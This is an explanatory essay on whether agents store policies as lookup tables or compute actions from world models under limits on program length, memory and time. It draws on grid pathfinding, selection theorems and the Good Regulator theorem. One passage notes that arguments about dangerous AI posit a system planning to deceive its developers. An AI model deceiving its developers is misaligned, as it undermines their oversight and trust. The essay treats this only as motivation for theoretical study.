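# Lookup tables versus compressed world models under time and space limits

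## Two ways to produce the same behaviour, and what each one costs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations from its surroundings and responds with actions. Chess programs and robot vacuum cleaners are examples. An agent can store the right action for every situation in advance and look it up, or it can store a description of its surroundings and use that to work out the action on the spot. Both methods can produce exactly the same actions, but the first tends to take a lot of space and the second a lot of time.

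### Policies and mechanisms

A policy is the rule that assigns an action to everything the agent may have observed, whatever mechanism carries it out. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, chose this neutral term because the thing it describes may or may not have the parts people usually imagine inside an agent: a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and some representation of what the agent values.

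In the simplest mathematical setting, the agent always sees the complete state of its environment, and a policy is a function from states to actions. With N states and m actions available in each, there are m^N possible policies. The best policy collects the most reward over time, where reward is a score attached to each state. Two programs that compute the same function therefore have the same expected reward in every environment, so measuring reward cannot distinguish them. One of the two could always be a giant table that lists the right action for each possible sequence of observations.

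In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. They assume at the start that every possible set of transition probabilities (the chances that an action taken in one state leads to each of the others) is equally likely. In an environment with N states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal then provides exactly N log₂ m bits of information. Ties between policies almost never happen, and swapping the labels on the actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another one is, so each of the m^N policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Identifying one of m^N equally likely policies takes log₂(m^N) bits, which is N log₂ m.

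That is also the number of bits needed to list the policy, one action per state. The information is present whether a list or a planner produces the actions, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form a model inside the agent would take.

A lookup table stores a separate entry for each input it can answer and retrieves that entry when given the input. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) gives a usable test. A mechanism is a lookup table if, for every input, one can point to a row and name the input and output it belongs to. A table still passes if its entries are rewritten in a shorter code, as long as the rows remain.

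A world model is a stored description of how the environment behaves, from which the agent can work out the consequences of its actions. People use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. It adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. A street map, for example, omits the colour of the houses but is still useful for finding the way home. A world model does not choose actions by itself, so something has to query it. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, pictures two subsystems with a narrow interface between them. The world model takes in observations and answers queries, and the search process takes in a goal and returns a plan.

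A compressed policy is a short mechanism that reproduces a table's answers, but it need not contain a model of how the environment behaves. Altair gives the example of an agent that always reaches the end of a maze without loops by keeping to the left wall. This one-line rule replaces a table covering every such maze, yet it includes no map of any of them.

Most real software mixes lookup tables with computation. For example, a program that squares the last digit of a whole number could find the digit by arithmetic and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. Harwood, answering readers who raised such hybrids, counts this program as really computing the function, because it works for inputs of any size and its arithmetic step captures something true about the function. Asking whether a program is a table or a model therefore often means asking which part does most of the computation.

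### What an agent can run short of

Description length is the number of bits needed to write down the agent's program, including any table or map stored in it.

Carried memory is the information an agent keeps from past observations until it must act. Unlike the program, which is complete before the agent observes anything, carried memory fills up as the agent makes observations. The two are easy to confuse because both take up space in a computer.

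Decision time is the number of sequential steps between receiving an input and acting on it. Steps that run in parallel count as one step.

A further requirement is precomputation, work done before the input arrives, whose results the agent stores for later use. The agent may not do this work itself, as it usually happens once and often on a much bigger machine than the one that will make the decisions. For a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, precomputation is training.

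### A worked example

An agent moves on a grid of n by n cells, some of which hold fixed obstacles. It receives its current cell and a goal cell, and must choose whether to move up, down, left or right. It should take the first step of a shortest route to the goal.

A lookup table for this task needs an entry for each pair of start and goal. There are n² possible starts and n² possible goals, so the table has n⁴ entries. Each entry uses two bits to specify one of four moves, so the whole table takes 2n⁴ bits. Choosing a move requires a single lookup.

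The alternative is to store a map, with one bit per cell to mark it as open or blocked, and a short program that searches it, such as breadth-first search. The search begins at the goal and marks every open cell one move away, then every open cell two moves away, and so on until it reaches the agent. The agent then moves to the neighbouring cell from which the search reached it. The search visits each cell at most once, so it takes at most n² steps if each visit counts as one step.

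| | Table of first moves | Map with search |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 2n⁴ bits | n² bits, plus the search program |
| Storage at n = 10 | 20,000 bits | 100 bits, plus the program |
| Storage at n = 1,000 | 250 gigabytes | 125 kilobytes, plus the program |
| Decision time | one retrieval | up to n² steps |
| Decision time at n = 1,000 | one retrieval | up to 1,000,000 steps |
| Precomputation, given a map | up to n⁴ steps | none |

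At n = 10 the choice hardly matters. The table fits in 2.5 kilobytes, the search finishes within a hundred steps, and the search program may well take more room than the map. At n = 1,000 the table is two million times the size of the map, and the agent with the map may need a million search steps before each move. It could avoid repeating the search by keeping the first route it found, but then it would be using carried memory.

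The table is enormous because it has to cover every goal from every starting cell. If the goal never changed, the table would need only one entry per cell, or 2n² bits, which is twice the size of the map. On the small grid that is 200 bits, almost certainly less than the map and the search program together. Harwood notes that, in general, a table can be shorter than the program that computes the answers when the number of inputs is small.

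The agent in this example needs no carried memory, because it sees its cell and its goal every time it has to move. If it saw the goal only once, at the start, it would have to carry about 20 bits on the large grid to remember which of a million cells it was heading for, whether it used the table or the map. If the obstacles were unknown beforehand and the agent had to discover them by bumping into them, the map would become carried memory of up to n² bits instead of part of the program.

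Precomputation is where the table's speed comes from. One outward search from a goal yields the first move from every start, so filling the table takes n² searches of up to n² steps each, or as many as a trillion steps on the large grid. Those searches need a map. In that case a world model did exist, in the workshop where somebody built the table, and the finished agent no longer contains it. (A builder without a map could fill the table by trial and error on the grid itself, more slowly.)

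Designers of navigation software face this trade-off in practice. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling, Goldberg and colleagues, 2015) describes the space needed to store the first step of every shortest path as prohibitive. In *Compressing Optimal Paths with Run Length Encoding*, Strasser, Botea and Harabor (2015) measured this space for video game maps. An uncompressed table of first moves for their largest map, a StarCraft map with 754,000 cells, would take 284 gigabytes. They compressed it to 576 megabytes without losing any answers.

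Their method works because destinations close to each other usually share a first move. They number the cells so that neighbours on the map stay close together in the list, and store each run of identical first moves once. *Energy-Efficient Path Planning with Multi-Location Object Pickup for Mobile Robots* (2025) gives a small example with eight locations. From location D, the first move is towards E for three destinations and towards C for the other four. Two entries, E from position 1 and C from position 5, replace the whole row for D.

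The 576-megabyte file is a compressed policy. It no longer has a row for every pair of cells, so each query has to search through the runs, which takes about 176 billionths of a second on the StarCraft map. The layout of the terrain makes the compression possible, but the file records moves, not obstacles. It is still thousands of times bigger than a bare map of the same terrain, which would need roughly a hundred kilobytes at one bit per cell.

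Strasser and colleagues also report the results of a 2014 competition in which programs found paths on 132 grid maps. Their stored-answer entry returned a complete path in 145 microseconds on average, but it needed 28 gigabytes of data and about eight days of precomputation. A program that searched the map with only light preparation took about 14,500 microseconds, a hundred times as long, but needed only 20 megabytes of data and 12 seconds of precomputation. Another entry, which stored shortcuts through the map and searched over those, fell between these two on all three measures, at 362 microseconds, 2.4 gigabytes and 16 hours. Each of these programs is somewhere between a pure table and a pure search.

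All of this assumes the obstacles stay put. If one is removed, the agents are no longer equivalent, and they may behave very differently on the next input even though they behaved identically on every input tested so far. The agent with the map needs only one bit changed, and its next search will find any new short cut. The agent with the table keeps taking the old routes until somebody recomputes every entry that the opening affects.

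### What theorems about good performance leave out

That gap is why AI researchers want to know about mechanisms as well as scores. They can test a system in only a limited set of situations, and its internal structure is one of the few guides to what it will do in the others. Altair adds that in many arguments about dangerous AI, people describe a particular kind of internal structure, such as a system that plans to deceive its developers, and then estimate informally how likely training is to produce it. He would like to replace these estimates with theorems.

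A selection theorem is a result that lets us infer something about an agent's internal structure from how well it performs. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) proposed searching for such results as a research programme. Each theorem would describe what sort of agent survives a selection process such as natural selection, the training of a machine-learning system or competition for profit. He later complained that the best-known older results, including the proofs that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility, establish only that the agent behaves like one with a certain structure. A lookup table can also behave that way without having the structure.

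Newer theorems prove more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. It also distinguishes the claim that an agent can be built around a world model from the claim that it has to be, a distinction that earlier work tended to blur.

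The grid shows what "contain" means here. Suppose the outer two of three cells in a row are open and connected by some route, and an observer looks up the first move from one to the other in the big table. If the middle cell is open, the only shortest route goes through it, so the table gives a step into that cell. If the middle cell is blocked, the table gives a different move. With enough lookups of this kind, the observer could redraw most of the map, even though the table doesn't store one. The table would count as a world model on Nayebi's definition, which admits any internal mechanism sufficient to determine the relevant predictions. It would not count on the definition used above, because the agent never works anything out from it. The theorems are right that the information is present, but they do not settle how the agent stores or uses it.

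They could not easily have done so under their assumptions, which concern how well the agent performs and on which tasks. None of these assumptions limits the length of the agent's program or the number of steps it may take, and an agent with unlimited storage can always be a table. Real agents have limits, and it is not obvious whether adding one makes a world model more or less likely. On the large grid, a one-gigabyte limit on the program leaves room for the map but not the full table, while a ten-step deadline leaves enough time to use the table but not to run the search.

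## A limit on description length

Suppose the agent's program may be at most B bits long, counting everything stored in it, and nothing else is scarce. The agent can take as long as it likes over each decision. A common argument concludes that such an agent cannot be a lookup table and has to work its answers out. It has four premises:

1. The agent must act well on a very large number of different inputs.
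2. A lookup table needs a separate entry for every input, so its length grows with their number.
3. The limit B is smaller than the table.
4. Some program no longer than B gives equally good answers.

The first three premises rule out the lookup table. Without the fourth, the argument would show only that no program within the limit can do the task. The four premises together don't show that the program contains a world model, because a compressed policy, such as the left-wall rule for mazes, also satisfies them. That conclusion needs the further premise that the best way to compress the answers is to describe the world they come from.

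People usually give the argument informally. For example, *What Environment Properties Select Agents for World Modeling* grants that an infinite table of precomputed responses could imitate an agent perfectly, but dismisses it because machine-learning models have limited memory. The paper also qualifies the premise about many inputs, saying that their number matters only when their answers are hard to interpolate. If the right answer to a new situation lies between the answers to familiar ones, a system can handle many situations with a few learned responses.

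### Altair's filter

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair tries to formalize the argument mathematically. He imagines running every possible policy in a broad class of environments and discarding those that perform badly. Lookup tables remain, because every policy that performs well has a table version that performs equally well. He therefore also discards every policy whose description is longer than some limit.

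The second filter removes tables because a table needs a row for every sequence of observations the agent might have made, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. If the agent makes one of two possible observations at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of ten steps and about a trillion sequences of forty. A program that computes its answers can stay the same length. Altair hopes that the regularity that lets a shorter program reproduce the table will appear as structure inside that program. He expects the remaining programs to look more and more like agents with a model, a planner and values as the agent runs for longer, the required performance rises and the limit tightens. Ideally, someone could then calculate the least amount of agent structure a machine-learning system must have from its size, running time and performance.

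If the limit is too tight, no good policies remain. Altair avoids this by setting the limit no lower than the length of some policy that has the structure he is looking for. This guarantees that at least one agent remains, but policies without that structure may remain too. He does not claim to have a theorem or even a conjecture, since nobody has defined the "degree of agent structure" that the theorem would be about.

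### How many correct answers rule out a table

The part of the argument about tables is easier to make exact. Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates the length of the shortest table that could account for a program's correct answers.

Suppose a program has answered N different inputs correctly. If it did so from a table, the table has m = 2N entries, one for each input and one for each output. The program need not write these out in full. It can assign a short codeword to each distinct string and include a decoder that turns codewords back into strings. To do without separators, the codewords must remain readable when the program writes them one after another. The Kraft–McMillan inequality limits how short such codewords can be. If their lengths are l₁, l₂ and so on, then

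Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

A one-bit codeword uses up half of this allowance, and a ten-bit codeword uses less than a thousandth of it. If the string with codeword i appears nᵢ times in the table, the table's total length is Σ nᵢlᵢ. Minimising this total under the inequality gives lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ), so the commonest strings get the shortest codewords. The shortest possible table therefore takes

Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) bits.

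If all the entries are different, every nᵢ is 1 and the total is m log₂ m, or 2N log₂(2N).

A table of 500 correct pairs needs at least 9,966 bits, which just fits in a 10,000-bit program. For 502 pairs the minimum is 10,011 bits, so a 10,000-bit program that gets them all right cannot be a table. Harwood gives the example of a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. About 31,500 correct answers rule out a table for that program.

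The bound underestimates the table's length because it leaves out the decoder and the routine that searches the rows. Harwood considers a hundred inputs of a billion bits each. Written out in full, the inputs and outputs take 200 billion bits, whereas the formula gives about 1,500. If the strings are arbitrary, the decoder has to contain them, and the real table is far longer than the bound. However, excluding a table does not show that the program computes the function the tester had in mind, because it may compute another function that agrees on every input tested so far.

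Agents usually have only a few actions, so their outputs repeat. The small grid has 10,000 combinations of start and goal, and four possible moves. If the moves are equally common, Harwood's formula gives a minimum of about 173,000 bits. But the table of first moves takes only 20,000 bits.

The grid table beats the bound because it does not store its inputs. It is an array: the program calculates a position in the list from the start and goal, then reads the two bits it finds there. One can still point to a row and name the input it belongs to, so the array passes Harwood's own test for being a lookup table. His formula nevertheless charges it for N input entries that it does not contain. Counting outputs alone raises the number of correct answers needed to exclude a table from a 10,000-bit program:

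| Outputs | If the table stores inputs and outputs | If it is an array of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 502 | about 1,000 |
| Four moves, equally common | about 740 | 5,000 |
| Yes or no, equally common | about 790 | 10,000 |
| Yes for 1 input in 100 | about 850 | about 124,000 |

Arrays are convenient when the inputs are already numbered, as grid cells are. For other inputs, a program can use a hash function, which turns a long string into a row number. A commenter on the post raised this case. Harwood replied that he had assumed a table would return an error for any input it did not contain, and he treated a program with a hashing step as another hybrid. He agreed that the number of distinct outputs is the only basis for ruling out tables anywhere inside a program. An agent with four moves has only four distinct outputs, so no number of correct answers can show that its program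 contains no small tables.

Another reader proposed a program that can check an answer but has no way to find one except by trying every candidate in turn, like someone solving an equation by substituting every possible value of x. Harwood thought that the check must already contain the calculation. The reader correctly answered that one can check a solution without knowing how to solve the equation. Such a program can be very short and very slow, and a limit on length alone does not penalize slowness.

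A third objection was that calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood accepts this for programs that agree on every possible input. He argues that the interesting systems face more possible inputs than they can store, as humans do with sensory inputs and language models do with sentences. A table must then fail on some input that a program computing the function would get right. The reader still maintained that knowing whether a program is a table is rarely as useful as knowing which algorithm it runs. That seems right, because ruling out a table leaves every other mechanism possible, and most of them are not world models.

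### Whether a shorter program exists

Most functions have no program much shorter than their table. A yes-or-no function of n bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs, so its table of answers is 2ⁿ bits long, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. With n = 10, the table takes 1,024 bits and there are 2^1,024 functions. Fewer than 2^1,014 programs are more than ten bits shorter than the table, and each computes at most one of the functions. So fewer than one function in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than its table, and fewer than one in a million has a program more than twenty bits shorter. This holds in any programming language, because the limit depends only on how many programs of each length there can be.

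The same is true of good behaviour in a world without structure. Harwood and colleagues proved that every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, so drawing a world at random also draws its optimal policy at random. With 1,000 states and four actions, the policy takes 2,000 bits to list, and the chance that some program more than twenty bits shorter produces it is below one in a million. A complete world model would be much longer than the list, because an environment of this size has almost four million independent transition probabilities. An agent with one fixed goal in such a world should therefore store its policy as a list.

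Whether a shorter program exists, and how much shorter it can be, thus depends on how much regularity the environment has and whether the agent's answers reflect it. A shorter program does exist for the StarCraft map, where Strasser and colleagues shrank the table of first moves about five-hundredfold.

If a short program fits many observations, that is evidence that it will fit future ones. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* explains that this is because there are few short programs. Any small set of programs chosen in advance would do as well, however inelegant, because a small set is unlikely to contain a program that fits many observations by luck.

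The same reasoning applies to a limit on program length. A program that errs on 1% of inputs will answer T randomly chosen inputs correctly with probability 0.99^T. There are fewer than 2^10,001 programs of up to 10,000 bits, so the chance that any program with an error rate of 1% or more passes the whole test is at most 2^10,001 × 0.99^T. This falls below one in a million when T reaches about 691,000. A few hundred or a few thousand correct answers can rule out a table, but the length limit alone guarantees 99% accuracy on new inputs only after hundreds of thousands. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test, so it does not extend to a grid where somebody has moved an obstacle.

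### What a policy needs to keep succeeding

Altair also suggested requiring the policy to keep performing well as the class of environments expands. This filter does not rely on a particular length limit, because any finite table eventually lacks necessary rows. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from a fellowship at Dovetail Research, where Altair and Harwood work, proves a result of this kind.

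The agent faces an endless series of environments, each containing the states and goals of the previous one plus some new ones. The agent's score in an environment is the sum of its chances of success over all starting states and goals. One policy is more robust than another if its score grows faster as the environments grow.

A table policy lists actions for a finite number of inputs and uses one default action, such as "move left", for all others. As the environments grow, the list omits more and more combinations of starting state and goal. The table can then score at most a constant amount higher than a policy that always takes the default action, so it is no more robust than that policy.

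A policy that is more robust than every single-action policy therefore cannot be a table. At least two of its actions must each be the answer to infinitely many inputs, because otherwise a finite list plus a default would describe it completely. The post assumes that a finite automaton carries out the policy. This machine has a fixed number of internal states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes, and outputs the action attached to the state where it stops. Since inputs can be arbitrarily long but the number of states is fixed, the machine must revisit some states on long inputs. Each of the two actions needs a loop that leads to it, so the automaton contains at least two distinct loops.

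In the proof, loops count as different if they lead to different actions, so a single ring of states can count as two loops. For example, a two-state automaton that switches state at every symbol gives one action after inputs of even length and another after inputs of odd length. It has all the structure the theorem guarantees but contains no description of any environment. The post itself says the result is a long way from showing that a policy is an agent. The loops mean that the policy treats infinitely many inputs alike because of some pattern they share. To be part of a world model, the pattern would also have to correspond to how the environment behaves, and the agent would have to use it to predict something.

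### From shorter answers to a model of the world

A short program can compress the answers without describing the world, and when the goal never changes, this program may well be shorter than a world model. The case for a world model is strongest when the goals vary, because one model can serve them all.

Consider a world with 1,000 states and four actions, where each action always leads from a given state to the same next state, chosen without any pattern. A program needs 4,000 entries of ten bits each, or 40,000 bits, to describe this world. An agent with only one destination can list the best action for every state in 2,000 bits, a twentieth of that length. But an agent that may have to reach any of the 1,000 states needs 1,000 such lists, or two million bits, fifty times the length of the description. These lists compress well despite the world's lack of pattern because they all follow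 from the same 4,000 facts. A program that stores those facts and a search routine can reach every destination. Ignoring the length of the search routine, this program becomes shorter than the lists at about twenty destinations.

This shows that a program with a world model can be short, but a compressed policy could still be shorter, and training might not find the program with the model. The agent also has to search before it moves, and a limit on length does not restrict the time this takes.

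*General agents contain world models* studies the same connection between goals and models, but sets a condition on the agent's performance and no limit on description length. Richens and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, on every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

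The proof infers the agent's knowledge of the world from how it chooses between bets. Suppose an observer wants to know the chance that a step onto an icy cell carries the agent forward. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can begin with action L and succeed if at most k of its next n steps onto the ice carry it forward, or begin with action R and succeed if more than k do. A competent agent begins with the action that is more likely to succeed. If n is 100 and the agent switches from R to L when k reaches 30, the chance is about 30%. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers all the transition probabilities.

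For a true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3, a failure rate of 10% and goals of depth 101, the estimate is within 0.068 of the truth. Making the goals a hundred times deeper reduces this margin to a tenth. An agent that fails often can still reveal an accurate model if it meets the bound on deep enough goals. The guarantee is weakest for rare events, because a small absolute error can be much larger than the event's probability.

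The same paper shows that this result depends on goals that take more than one step. If an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the very next step, its choices place no limits on any transition probability, so it does not need to have learned a world model.

They also tested the extraction on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent learned from randomly generated experience and failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

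That result is reassuring, because few real agents could meet the theorem's assumption. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any failure rate below 100%, a suboptimal deterministic policy that looks only at the current state and the goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore examine the agent one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. For the example above, their bound on the error is 0.032, less than half the earlier figure. However, their procedure compares the agent's implied estimate with the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability.

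An agent may therefore know the crucial steps of a task well, such as how to log in to a website, and be wrong about everything else. Nayebi similarly points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations its goals never test. A tight limit on length favors models that leave such distinctions out. If the agent's goals vary only a little, the shortest adequate model may cover only a small part of the world.

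Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could decide every bet by coin toss, and its choices would reveal nothing. He also extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The optimal policy in the proof has to get only the opening bet right. After that, it moves at random until it happens to try the relevant transition often enough. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to the agent's observations, an optimal agent in a world where every state looks the same would not need to know the transition probabilities.

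For agents that do not randomise, he also simplifies the bets to a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. If the true chance of success is 0.3, an ideal agent prefers 29 successes to 100 failures but prefers 100 failures to 30 successes, which places the chance between 0.296 and 0.302. The error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem. But both outcomes are almost impossible. Even the best agent would achieve 29 successes in a row less than once in a quadrillion attempts, so nobody could confirm from an agent's record that it is nearly optimal at such goals.

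A complete table would also pass the extraction test, just as an observer could redraw the grid from its table of first moves, so the theorem alone doesn't show which mechanism the agent uses. A limit on description length can narrow the options. The environment in the experiment by Richens and colleagues has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. If an observer offers 50 bets on each, a table of the agent's opening choices takes 100,000 bits. But an ideal agent's choices on any one transition are a run of R followed by a run of L, so the table only needs to store where the switch occurs. That takes less than six bits per transition, or under 12,000 bits in total. The position of the switch divided by 50 is approximately the transition probability, so the compressed table describes how the environment behaves.

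Even this list is not yet a world model in the sense used here, because a program that consults it only to settle bets never works out the consequences of actions for any other purpose. It would become a model if a planner used the same numbers to pursue new goals. If its program must be short, an agent that is competent at every goal up to depth n has a strong reason to use the numbers that way. Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n, so storing a separate answer for each quickly becomes impossible. The limit on length therefore rules out a lookup table, and the theorem shows what information its replacement must contain.

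### Regulators and shared information

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in control theory stating that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem's "model" is only a deterministic policy, which could assign the same action to every state. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) restates the claim in terms of description length.

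Ruffini treats the world and the regulator as two programs that exchange signals. The complexity of a record, such as a series of temperature readings, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A running thermostat keeps the difference between a room's temperature and the desired one close to a regular pattern, so the record of that difference has a shorter description than it would with the thermostat off, when it follows the weather. He calls the difference between the two description lengths Δ. The regulator "contains a model" if knowing its program makes the shortest description of the world shorter, and M is the number of bits saved.

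The theorem assumes that shorter programs are more probable beforehand, with each extra bit halving the probability. Given the regulated record, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is then at most

C · 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the pair. If the regulator shortens the record by 30 bits but shares only ten bits with the world, the factor is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Ruffini concludes that the larger the gap, the less likely it is that the regulator shares little information with the world. Nobody can compute the shortest description exactly, so he suggests estimating the gap with ordinary file-compression software.

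M measures shared information. It does not imply that the regulator contains a copy of the world or uses any particular mechanism. Apart from small correction terms, M cannot exceed the length of the regulator's program, so a limit on description length also limits how much of a model an agent can have in this sense.

The theorem also handles one simple case badly. Suppose a noisy machine has an off switch, and the regulator only holds the switch down. The record changes from complicated to constant, which makes Δ large, but the regulator's program is only a few bits long and so can share only a few bits with the machine. The theorem assigns this pair a low probability because a complicated machine is an unlikely source of a constant record. Ruffini explains that his calculation conditions on the regulated record alone, and uses the unregulated one only to show that the world must be complex.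 An observer who has seen both records already knows that the machine is complicated. That knowledge counts equally against every possible regulator, so it gives no reason to prefer a regulator with a detailed model of the machine to one that holds down the switch.

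## A limit on the memory carried from past observations

Suppose now that the program can be any length and the agent can take any amount of time over each decision, but it can keep only a few bits from its past observations to use when it acts. A program's length doesn't determine how much it carries forward, since a program of only a few lines may record everything it observes, and one that contains a billion-row table may carry a single bit from one moment to the next.

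The limit matters when the agent's current observation leaves out something relevant, as when the agent on the grid saw its goal only once. Researchers call such environments partially observable. An agent's belief state is the probability of each possible hidden state, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. These probabilities are a Bayesian posterior, which means they are updated on the evidence by Bayes' rule.

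### Twenty flips of a coin

An agent sees the record of 20 flips of a coin. The coin's bias is unknown, and every bias was equally likely before the flips. Somebody then takes the record away and offers the agent a ticket that pays $1 if the next flip lands heads. The agent learns the ticket's price only after the record is gone.

The full record takes 20 bits, but the order of the flips doesn't matter for estimating the bias, so the number of heads is enough. After h heads, the chance of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/22, and the agent should buy the ticket if it costs less than that. There are 21 possible counts, all equally likely here, so the count takes log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. As *Sufficient Statistics* explains, once the summary is known, the original data give no further information about the unknown quantity.

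The posterior is a curve that shows how plausible each possible bias is. Only 21 such curves can arise from 20 flips, and the count identifies the right one, so 4.4 bits are enough to specify the whole curve.

If the ticket always costs 52 cents, the agent needs only one bit of memory, to record whether to buy or refuse. It should buy after 11 or more heads, when the chance of another head is at least 12/22, or about 55%. It should refuse after ten or fewer, when the chance is at most 50%.

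### From Conant and Ashby to Wentworth

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) illustrate their theorem with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's flight is the state of the system, the hunter is the regulator, and the two together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of unpredictability, is as low as possible.

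In their proof, Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that, in the same state, sometimes takes an action leading to outcome A and sometimes one leading to outcome B. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable, so this regulator is not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest such regulator always takes the same action in that state. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns one action to each state, a model.

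That is only a policy, as Richens and colleagues objected, but Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) points out that the proof also assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. He repairs the theorem in three steps.

He first lets the regulator see observations instead of the state. If the observations determine the state, the old proof still works, and the simplest optimal regulator's action depends only on the state.

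Next he allows the observations to leave the state uncertain, and replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. If two sets of observations lead to the same posterior, the agent faces the same decision problem after both, so the simplest optimal agent acts the same way. This result still describes only behaviour, a criticism that Harwood, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, makes of this version, the 1970 theorem and his own generalization.

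The last step introduces the memory limit. Observations X arrive, and the agent keeps a summary M and loses the rest. Further information Y then determines which problem the agent must solve, and the agent acts on M and Y alone. Wentworth proves that the smallest M that still allows optimal choices is equivalent to the posterior over the system's state S. For any two possible observations x and x′,

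M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

Keeping x and x′ apart would waste memory if their posteriors are the same, because the best action is then the same for every value of Y. If the posteriors differ, the best actions differ for some value of Y, and an agent that merged x and x′ would make a mistake there. In the coin example, X is the record of flips, Y is the price and M is the number of heads.

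### What fails without each condition

Wentworth lists four conditions for this result:

1. The agent's decisions are optimal, in the sense of maximizing expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one stage, and the agent has to keep what it learned earlier until it decides.
3. Keeping information is costly, so the agent keeps as little as optimal decisions allow.
4. Whenever two possible observations lead to different posteriors, at least one later problem has a different best answer under each.

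An agent that accepts slightly worse than optimal decisions can treat 10 and 11 heads alike, and will lose money only at prices between 50 and 55 cents. If the agent can still see the record when the price appears, it can choose directly from the record without remembering anything. If nothing limits its memory, it can keep all 20 flips and bet just as well, but its memory is then a recording rather than a belief.

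Most of the weight rests on the condition that later problems vary enough. The number of bits the agent needs in the coin example depends almost entirely on which prices it might face:

| Possible ticket prices | Groups of counts to distinguish | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent only | 1 | none |
| 52 cents only | 2 | 1 bit |
| 25, 52 or 75 cents | 4 | 2 bits |
| Any whole number of cents | 21 | about 4.4 bits |

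A ticket priced at one cent is always worth buying, so the flips don't affect the decision. If prices instead vary in whole-cent steps, the steps are small enough to distinguish every count from its neighbours. Varied goals play the same role as varied prices in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, but that theorem sets no limit on memory.

What the agent must remember also depends on what the later problems are about. If it might have to bet on whether the third flip was heads, the count is no longer enough, and if it might have to bet on any of the flips, it must keep all 20 bits. Wentworth's theorem avoids this because its later problems depend on the system's state and not directly on the earlier observations. The summary is therefore a belief about whatever the later problems depend on, which may be a small part of the world.

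### Belief-like contents in a table

The theorem in Wentworth's post determines which observations an agent's memory must distinguish, but not how the agent computes its summary of them or turns that summary into an action. It therefore supports only the "remember" part of one reader's conclusion that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will provably build, remember and use internal models of their environments.

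Suppose the flips arrive one at a time and the agent keeps a running count. It can update the count with a table that has one entry for each combination of current count and new flip. The table has 42 entries of five bits each, or 210 bits. A second table can hold the decision to buy or refuse for each count and each price from 1 to 99 cents, which takes another 2,079 bits.

An agent using these two tables bets optimally at every price. The tables contain no probabilities and no description of a coin, and the agent does no arithmetic. Yet after the last flip its memory is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, as the theorem requires. Whoever filled in the tables probably used Bayes' rule to compute the entries in advance.

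The same construction works whenever the possible summaries, observations and later problems are finite in number, because a limit on carried memory does not restrict the length of the program. Such a limit can therefore force an agent to have belief-like contents without ruling out that it works by lookup tables. The tables would be enormous for a large enough problem, but only a limit on description length would exclude them.

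(While the flips are still arriving, even the agent that will only ever see a price of 52 cents needs more than one bit. Around the middle of the sequence it has to distinguish 11 situations, because it doesn't yet know whether the count will reach 11.)

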